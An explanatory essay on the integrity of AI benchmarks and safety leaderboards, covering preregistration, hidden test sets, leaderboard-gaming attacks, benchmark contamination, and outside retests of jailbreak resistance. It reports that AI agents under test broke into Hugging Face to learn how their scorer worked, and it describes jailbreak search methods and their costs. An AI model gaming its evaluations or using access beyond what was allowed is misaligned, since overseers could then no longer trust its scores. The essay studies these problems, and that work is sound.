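It is unclear how often any of this happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on nine capability benchmarks that developers had optimised for and ten that they had not. It found no statistically significant sign of optimisation or strategic reporting. This is some evidence against a large effect, but comparing so few benchmarks could miss a moderate one, and the study did not cover safety tests.

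### Registering a test before running it

The main remedy in medicine and psychology is preregistration. Researchers deposit a dated plan of what they will test, how they will score it and what result would count against their claim. Readers can then compare the published results with the plan. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Its own preregistered study of how harnesses affect safety scores found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

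A plan for an AI test can be exact. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) registered its prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts in a version-control system, where any later change would be visible. Its software also stopped if the provider returned a model name that didn't match the plan. A safety tester who can't publish the prompts could register a cryptographic hash of them instead.

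The obvious way to cheat at preregistration is to run the test first and register it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this by registering a test for models that haven't been released yet. After trying 11 set-ups on 14 existing models, the researchers fixed their plan on 25 March 2026 and committed to using the first eligible model released after that date, which was Grok 4.20. This works well for outsiders, but a developer has access to its own models long before release, so it would have to register the test before it had a version to try.

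Registration also fails if a developer can register twenty plans and mention only one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested, and a public registry would let anyone count the plans. A registered test can still be weak. Testers will also find attacks they hadn't planned for, and they should publish those too, labelled as unplanned.

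For safety reports, it is most useful to register which result would change the developer's mind. Reed and colleagues looked for such results in the three reports and found no concrete ones.

### Publishing every entry, and the case for private tests

Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to ban withdrawal and publish every variant's score permanently. Readers could then see whether a winner came from one attempt or 27, and adjust for that. Singh and colleagues also suggest limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. The best of three equally good variants scores about 0.85s too high on average, compared with 2s for the best of 27. But a developer could still test nine sets of three in turn, so a host would need to limit the total number of variants tested for each release.

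None of these rules covers tests that developers run on their own machines. If a benchmark's prompts are public, a developer can privately test 100 versions and submit only the best, and the leaderboard would correctly show one entry. Bans and limits work better when the host controls the test, as on the Arena, where only the host can supply the votes.

The strongest argument against these rules is that private testing helps developers find faults before release. According to The Decoder, the Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models fit people's preferences. The argument is even more persuasive for safety. A developer that scraps a variant after finding that it gives out weapons instructions has done the right thing. If the host published that failure under the developer's name, some developers would test less or avoid outside testers.

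A host can allow private tests without letting them determine the score. The developer would test as many variants as it liked, choose one and declare it final. The host would then test that version once on new prompts and publish the result whatever it was, along with the number of variants tested. In the earlier example of ten equally safe models, the winner scored 1.3% in private testing, but its score on the new test would on average be its true rate of 2%.

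## How well do hidden test sets protect a leaderboard?

A final test on new prompts is fair only if the developer hasn't already seen them. Many hosts therefore keep a hidden test set, where submitters don't get the answers, or don't get the test items at all. This prevents developers from training a model on the answers. If the host also runs the model, the developer can't rewrite a bad reply before the judge sees it.

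Hiding the test set doesn't solve several other problems. A developer can still train on similar prompts, send the host a more cautious model than customers get, or try many versions and submit the best. A lenient judge is just as lenient on hidden prompts. And every score the host publishes reveals a little about the hidden answers.

### Who can see the test?

The weakest way to hide a test set is to publish the questions and keep only the answers secret. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, does this. Entrants download the test questions and upload their predictions. They can't train on the answer key, but they can work out the answers themselves or pay experts to do so. On a safety test, hiding the answers protects almost nothing, because the right response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, and a developer that has the requests can train its model to refuse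 each one.

Hiding the questions as well prevents this, but then the host has to run the test, since submitters can't answer questions they haven't seen. For a closed model, the host normally sends its questions through the developer's API, so they reach the developer's servers even if the host runs every test itself, as the ARC Prize Foundation does. Whether the developer keeps them depends on its policy or its contract with the host.

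*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that a test has leaked once anyone sends it over a network. That seems too strict for the first model tested, since its training was finished before the questions arrived, but it is a reasonable worry about the developer's next model. Safety prompts are also easy to find in a server's logs, because hundreds of questions about weapons from one account look nothing like ordinary use.

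The best protection is to run the model offline on machines the developer can't reach, so that the questions never leave the leaderboard's host. But the host needs the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models unless the developer hands them over or both sides use protected hardware.

Hosts must also protect the test from the systems they are testing. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how their benchmark's scorer worked, according to an independent review reported in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

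### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

A submitter can raise its score on a hidden test without reading a single question, as Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder*. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes/no questions, and the host reports the accuracy of every submission. The submitter does the following:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept lists give.

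A random list scores about 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n, or 0.79 percentage points for n = 4,000. The kept lists average about 50.6%, so each of them is a very slightly better guide to the answers than a coin toss. A majority vote adds up these small advantages. If the submitter sends k lists and keeps about half, the expected accuracy of the vote is roughly

Φ(0.8 × √(k/2n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 1,000 submissions, this gives about 61%. Picking the best of the 1,000 random lists, which is ordinary best-of-N selection, would give only about 52.6%.

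The submitter learns nothing about the subject of the test from this attack. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the public score used 4,000 of the 12,000 hidden answers, and the submitter's final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores prevents the attack only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, where n is the number of answers used for the public score. In this example, that is 1.6 points. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is too fine to prevent it.

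Most safety tests don't consist of yes/no questions, and few developers would submit random answers. But a developer that keeps only the changes that improve its score is using the same information, more slowly. Reporting a separate score for each type of harm reveals more information than reporting a single total.

### The Ladder rule

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a team's new score only when it is clearly better than the team's best so far. If a submission beats that best score by more than a margin η, the host publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the host repeats the old score.

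Under this rule, a random list that is slightly better than average gets the same response as one that is slightly worse, so the submitter can't tell which to keep. The published score can also improve only about 1/η times, however many submissions the team makes. Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the largest error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions. If the leaderboard publishes exact scores, the attack can produce an error that grows as √(k/n). On a test with 4,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the error from the attack by ten but raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only about 11%.

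One version of the rule sets the margin to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the team's best, so the host doesn't have to guess a good value. Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest about photo quality. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten that were not statistically significant. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) later added randomness to the rule and proved a tighter limit on its error.

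A submitter with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the host would need about ten times as many items if a submitter had ten accounts.

The rule also hides small improvements that may be real. Suppose a developer's best model gives 20 unsafe replies to 1,000 prompts, its new one gives 16, and the two models' results differ on 30 prompts. The standard error of the difference is about √30, or 5.5 prompts, so the improvement of four would not change the published score. This hurts an honest developer, although a difference of four could easily be luck.

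### Did Kaggle's entrants overfit?

Adaptive overfitting means fitting a model to the quirks of a test by using the test repeatedly. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for it in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits each hidden test set into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and Kaggle uses the private part to choose the winner. If entrants had overfitted, their public scores would tend to be higher than their private ones.

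The researchers found little sign of this. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, which they examined most closely, the average gap between public and private scores was within two points, and the private score was about as likely to be higher as the public one. The largest competition, with 35,247 submissions, also showed no large effect. Even among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions, gaps were about one point at most.

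Five competitions had larger gaps, but all of them had unusual test sets. One had an uneven split between the public and private parts. Another had only 90 public test items, and a third had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people.

There are at least two explanations for why the attack's effects didn't appear in practice. Blum and Hardt point out that people effectively follow the Ladder rule when they use the public score only to check whether a new attempt is clearly better than their last one. Mania et al. (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that models built for the same benchmark tend to make the same predictions, so testing one more similar model reveals little about the hidden answers.

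These results are good evidence that ordinary repeated testing does little harm on a large test, but weaker evidence about safety leaderboards, because safety tests are often small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, while AdvBench has 520 prompts and Scale's retired board had 1,000. A test that includes many rewordings of the same prompts is effectively smaller still, like the test whose recordings came from seven people.

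Kaggle's entrants also had little reason to game the public score, because they knew the private one would decide the prizes. A developer has much more to gain from gaming a leaderboard whose only score is public. And the study did not cover contamination, which is a bigger concern for language models because they train on much of the public internet.

Hardt, who worked on both the attack and the Kaggle study, now considers AI benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Yet his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that anyone who believes AI has progressed must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. These views may be compatible because, according to the publisher's description of the book, Hardt finds that the main scientific product of benchmarks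 is the ranking of models, not the measurement of any one of them. A test can rank models correctly even if every score on it is too high.

That helps a customer choosing between two models. It helps a developer much less in deciding whether a model is safe to release, because that decision may depend on whether the model gives harmful replies 0.1% or 5% of the time.

### FrontierMath and the developer that owned the test

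FrontierMath, a capability benchmark of very hard math problems, shows why it matters who pays for a private test. Epoch AI built it and kept nearly all the problems unpublished. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rival models solved around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

A month later, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had much more access than readers had known. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had their solutions. The exception was a 50-problem holdout set, still being prepared, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement.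 Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to the post described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that drew attention to the funding, urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. A promise not to train on the problems would still allow other uses. A developer could, for example, use the problems to find out which areas of mathematics its model was bad at, then write new training problems in those areas.

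Epoch AI ran its own test of o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the set of problems had also changed, so the score isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated.

The held-out problems give a more direct check. If a developer has benefited from seeing solutions, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro:

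| Difficulty | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the Tier 4 gap was in the opposite direction from what cheating would produce, which is mildly reassuring. However, the ten-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a holdout of 53 problems could easily miss an unfair advantage of that size.

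The holdout was also not entirely secret. OpenAI had the questions for all of Tiers 1–3 and could have hired mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI did not give OpenAI the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems as part of the deal. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes testing several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, by entering the unpublished problems into the developers' web apps. After that, keeping the questions out of future training depended on the developers.

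### Two coding benchmarks in one year

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified hid its tests only from the model being evaluated. The bugs, the original programmers' fixes and the tests were all on the public internet, where AI developers collect training data.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

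The other reason is that many tests were faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited tasks. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, though the other 362 could contain faults that this audit didn't look for. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for real progress.

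Faulty tasks can also help expose leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task description didn't require but that a later version of the software included. A model that passes a test by meeting an unstated requirement has probably either seen the answer or made a lucky guess. A wrong entry in a hidden answer key could also expose a leak, because a model that hasn't seen the key is unlikely to give that particular wrong answer.

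OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has harder tasks and showed fewer signs of leakage. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the recommendation lasted five months. By then, the best score on the benchmark's public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its audit of the 731 public tasks. Software first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

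A score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 tasks. If 200 were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count of 249, it must have passed at least 105. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete work, but the agents listed this as the main flaw in only about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. The other broken tasks the model passed must have had overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions. The model may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fix, or the auditors may have called some tasks broken that a good programmer could still solve.

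### Who can find the errors in a hidden test?

Hiding a test makes contamination less likely, but it also means that only the people who hold the test can find its mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI built, because anyone can download its public tasks. The benchmark also includes tasks from private software, and outsiders can't check whether those have similar faults.

In May 2026, about 18 months after FrontierMath's launch, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1–4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the organisation ultimately corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. Epoch AI deserves credit for finding and announcing the errors, but until it did, most readers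 had no way to discover them.

Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts. The old scores had therefore understated how good AI was at mathematics. This fits Hardt's view that benchmarks are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring their ability.

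A host can let outsiders look for errors without publishing the whole test, for example by releasing a small random sample. If 42% of a test's problems contain errors, a random sample of 12 has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.58¹²) of including at least one flawed problem. The sample has to be random because a host that chooses which problems to publish will probably check those most carefully. It also has to be small enough that the host can do without those problems in future scoring. Outsiders might need hours or days to check each problem if the test is as hard as FrontierMath, though AI has made checking faster.

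Another option is to let independent reviewers see the hidden items under a confidentiality agreement and publish what they find. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should have an "audit trail" with the results of such reviews, the steps taken against leakage and any separate score on cleaner items. OpenAI's own audits fell short of this because it did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't easily check its 30% figure or recalculate old scores without the broken tasks.

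### Hidden prompts on a safety leaderboard

Some safety test prompts are dangerous, which gives testers a reason besides fairness to hide them. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may work on other models. Expert questions about making a pathogen show readers which steps the experts think are important, and the reference answers could supply the missing instructions.

Once a host has replaced a mathematics test, it can publish the old one so that outsiders can look for mistakes. The host of a safety leaderboard may never be able to do this, because dangerous material can stay dangerous long after the leaderboard stops using it. Safety leaderboards therefore depend more on confidential reviewers than mathematics leaderboards do. Their hosts can still publish the categories of harm, the number of prompts in each, the judge's error rates and some of the milder prompts.

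AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines open and hidden prompts. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has 24,000 prompts covering 12 types of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. Half are practice prompts that developers can use to test their own models. MLCommons keeps the other half hidden and uses them for official grades. If a developer publishes its score on the practice prompts, that score is self-reported and not an official grade.

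A hidden set of prompts makes it easier to catch a developer that has trained on the practice set. Suppose each set has 12,000 prompts, and a model gives unsafe replies to 1% of the practice prompts and 2% of the hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is about 0.16 points, so the gap is more than six standard errors. If the two sets are equally difficult, chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 500 prompts in each set, the same gap would be only about 1.3 standard errors.

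The size of the hidden set also matters for the top grade, "excellent", which requires unsafe replies to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. By the rule of three, finding no unsafe replies in 1,000 prompts is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.3%, so a test of that size could not support an "excellent" grade. Finding none in 12,000 independent prompts would lower the limit to 0.025%.

MLCommons reports results in five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". Like the Ladder rule, these coarse grades make it harder to learn about the hidden prompts from repeated tests, because a developer that makes a small change to its model will usually get the same grade as before and can't tell whether the change helped. But customers also can't tell apart two models with the same grade, even if one gives twice as many unsafe replies as the other.

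AILuminate's hidden prompts still reach the developer's servers whenever MLCommons tests a closed model through its API. A developer that kept them could train its next model to refuse those exact requests. MLCommons would not detect this from the practice prompts, because the model would look safer on the hidden set than on the practice set. To detect it, MLCommons would need to add new hidden prompts regularly and compare each model's results on the old and new ones.

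## How have safety claims fared when outsiders tested them?

When outsiders retest a developer's safety claim, they often get a slightly or much worse result. The best-documented cases involve image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. An attacker can make a classifier mistake a cat for a lorry by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers have published many defences against this, usually with a score for how well each one works.

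### Retesting defences for image classifiers

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still gets right when an attacker can change each one within a fixed limit. Calculating it exactly would mean checking every permitted change, which is impractical for a large model, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images the classifier still gets right. True robust accuracy can't be higher than this estimate, but it can be much lower, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images.

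An attack can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's confidence. If a developer multiplies a classifier's raw scores by 1,000, its decisions stay the same, because the highest score is still the highest. But its confidence rounds to 100% and the gradient rounds to zero, so the attack can't tell which changes would help. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published model. One common type of attack left it with 80% accuracy, while a combination of attacks brought it down to 40%. (Its developers had reported 43%, so they had evidently used a better attack.)

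Croce and Hein built a standard test, AutoAttack, from four attacks that need no tuning by hand. A picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. They tested 49 models from recent papers and measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one. The exception scored 52.84% against a reported 52.81%. Nine more tests, on defences that add randomness to a classifier, all gave lower scores than the developers had reported.

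The typical drop in the retest was about four points, but scores fell by more than ten points for 13 of the 49 models, and by more than 30 for eight. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the defence with the best reported score under the usual limit on changes had claimed 68.7%, more than 20 points above a well-known model from 2018. It scored 36.5% in the retest, below the 2018 model's 44.0%.

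The true record may be even worse. Some developers did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model or code, and developers with a weak defence have less reason to help someone attack it.

### How RobustBench handles stronger attacks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made the standard test, AutoAttack, a requirement for its leaderboard. Developers provide a public paper and the model itself, and the host runs the test instead of relying on their figures. If the host doesn't have the model yet, it can temporarily list the developer's own AutoAttack score, marked "unverified", but may remove it if the developer never provides the model.

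A fixed test gives developers an incentive to build defences that stop only those four attacks. RobustBench therefore invites anyone to attack the listed models in other ways. A separate column shows the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced for each model, so a new attack can lower that figure but not raise it.

The software also warns the host when the standard test looks unreliable. Three of the four attacks use the gradient, while the fourth uses only the classifier's outputs. Because the fourth has less information, it shouldn't do better than the others. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points, the gradient is probably misleading, and the host flags the entry. One model had been flagged when the paper appeared. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and a longer run of the fourth attack lowered that to 7.4%.

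RobustBench does not accept some kinds of defence, such as classifiers with randomised outputs, because AutoAttack can't test them reliably. This keeps the scores trustworthy, but it would also exclude any such defence that was a real advance.

Some outside results have matched the developers' own almost exactly. For the top CIFAR-10 entry shown in the paper, the developers measured 66.56% and RobustBench measured 66.58%, a difference of two images in 10,000. The developers had run AutoAttack themselves, along with another attack. Such close agreement is good evidence that both ran the test correctly, although a stronger attack could still lower both figures.

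*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, but points out that it lists only models with defences, so readers can't see how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy.

### Four flagship models on one leaderboard

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested 12 defences for language models and found most of them far weaker than their developers had reported.

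The AI Security Leaderboard, which the nonprofit FAR.AI launched in July 2026, applies a standard set of attacks to commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Of the 1,500 attacks they prepared, software assembled 1,000 at random from mostly public components, and an experienced red teamer put together the other 500. An attack counts as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

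Trying every attack on every request with all four models would have taken more than two million trials, so the researchers used three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each area, and kept it in that area only if at least half of the attempts succeeded. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 requests with the same pass mark, and tested only those that passed again on all 72. An attack with a measured success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of getting through the first round, so the screening probably eliminated few good attacks.

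| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

For Gemini and Grok, the cost is what the researchers spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found none for Claude or GPT, so they used the rule of three to estimate how many working attacks they could have missed, and from that the least an attacker would probably have to spend. This lower limit is the same for both models, and for Gemini and Grok in biology, where the researchers also found none. It depends on how much they searched, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break.

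The researchers also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants only one universal jailbreak in a given area and confirms it on about 100 requests. Outside biology, this was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. FAR.AI's headline claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" therefore depends on the measure, but the order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried. All the estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude the attacker's time.

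The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, makes one claim that goes beyond the results. It says $58 is enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every area, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### Were the conditions identical?

FAR.AI describes the conditions as identical, which is nearly true. The attacks, requests and judges were the same, but the researchers tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three models and gave it a lower limit on reply length, which may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of replies. In the first round, the researchers also ran Claude and GPT at medium reasoning effort and Gemini and Grok at high effort. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to break, so this difference worked against Claude and GPT, the two models that did best. Neither the reply limit nor the reasoning effort could plausibly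 explain a gap of hundreds of jailbreaks.

The judge's errors matter more. The researchers used GPT-5.4-mini to rate each reply in three ways and counted a success only if all three ratings passed. Compared with human reviewers on 600 replies, this judge missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. With the earlier correction for judge errors, a measured success rate of 75% corresponds to a true rate of (75 − 2.3)/(76.4 − 2.3), or about 98%. The threshold for a universal jailbreak was therefore much higher than it appears, and the counts for Gemini and Grok are probably too low.

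In biology, the judge missed a third of the successful attacks. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average, too low to qualify as a universal jailbreak. This may help explain why the method found none in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same method found ten in Grok 4.3, the previous version. The judge must therefore miss fewer successes for some attacks than for others.

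Missed successes are a less likely explanation for the zeros in the Claude and GPT rows. When human reviewers read 100 replies each from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful attacks. Still, a zero on this leaderboard means only that a model resisted common attacks that don't change in response to its answers. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run at this scale. CAISI's account of Gray Swan's competition shows that people who can adapt their attacks tend to succeed eventually. The leaderboard also doesn't test agents, or whether the dangerous information a model gives is accurate.

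### What the developers did next

FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct mistakes and improve their defences. The public version includes no replies from them. By FAR.AI's own account in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, OpenAI and Google made fixes after its tests in 2025.

Such fixes don't always last, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. One of the 2025 tests measured how often models agreed to argue for extremely harmful positions. In a later round, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to do so in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on this test, but Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused.

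The four models from July now have successors, and Gray Swan published results for two of these successors in November 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attack gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are per attempt, so they can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks, but Google's model was again easier to break than OpenAI's.

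### DeepSeek's results and the US government's

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published safety results for its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and said R1 was much safer with the company's filter running. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives.

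In the same month, CAISI reached a harsher conclusion. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that DeepSeek's models lag behind US models in security and performance. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek's models complied with 95% to 100% of harmful requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the US models.

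These findings can all be true because the tests were so different. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them itself, without the company's filter. It could reach closed US models such as GPT-5 only through their developers' servers, where any filters would have been running. CAISI's figures are therefore a good guide for a business that plans to run R1 on its own machines, but not for someone who uses DeepSeek's app. CAISI also compared DeepSeek's models with much newer rivals than the GPT-4o version in DeepSeek's rating. The 95% to 100% figures cover only jailbreaks, while DeepSeek's rating summarises many kinds of test.

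A third set of results shows how much the choice of test matters. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected scores in November 2025 from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard and HELM's separate AIR-Bench. The best possible score on every test is 1.

| Test | What it covers | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | Plainly harmful requests | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Hostile prompts written by people | 0.96 | 0.99 |
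| XSTest | Telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| HarmBench | A wider range of harmful requests | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| AIR-Bench | Risks named in laws and company policies | 0.48 | 0.93 |

DeepSeek's supporters and critics could accurately quote different scores for R1, 0.98 and 0.47 respectively. HELM's HarmBench requests are undisguised, so R1's weakness also appears without jailbreaks.

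Averages can hide such a weakness. R1's average on the first five tests is 0.87, which seems fairly close to GPT-5's 0.98, even though R1's HarmBench score is less than half of GPT-5's. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines four public tests with one of the company's own and credits models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. Readers of a combined score like this should also look at the separate results.

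### Does CAISI's position affect its results?

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" when CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* links the evaluation to the government's AI Action Plan, which aims both to assess foreign models and to secure American leadership. CAISI therefore had a reason to choose tests on which DeepSeek would do badly, and DeepSeek had the opposite incentive.

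Later results make it less likely that bias explains the main finding. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a FAR.AI study, reports attacks on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. FAR.AI is not a government body, but it and Stanford are also based in the United States, so similar results from a laboratory in a country with less at stake would be more convincing.

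CAISI has also reported a favourable finding about a Chinese model. NIST describes GLM-5.2, from the developer Z.ai, as potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But CAISI's assessment also found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did. NIST adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks.

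In 2026 CAISI also tested V4 Pro's capabilities, and again the result depended on the test. V4 Pro scored 74% on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, seven points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept private, it scored 44%, 34 points behind GPT-5.5 at 78%, according to NIST. The gap could be wider on PortBench because V4 Pro's training data included public test items, or because PortBench requires different skills. CAISI had fixed its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked them based on the results.

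### What can company documents show?

Some evaluators rely mainly on company disclosures and don't test models themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material available by 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded the evidence in six subject areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

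Documents are good evidence of what a company has promised and published. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, its plan for what to do if a model becomes dangerous. Experts can read the framework to see whether it sets measurable limits, and the panel found that some do not. Documents are much weaker evidence that a company keeps its promises or that its safeguards work. If a system card describes a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, the experts can judge the description but can't rerun the test. Outside benchmark scores, such as HELM's, make up only a small part of the index.

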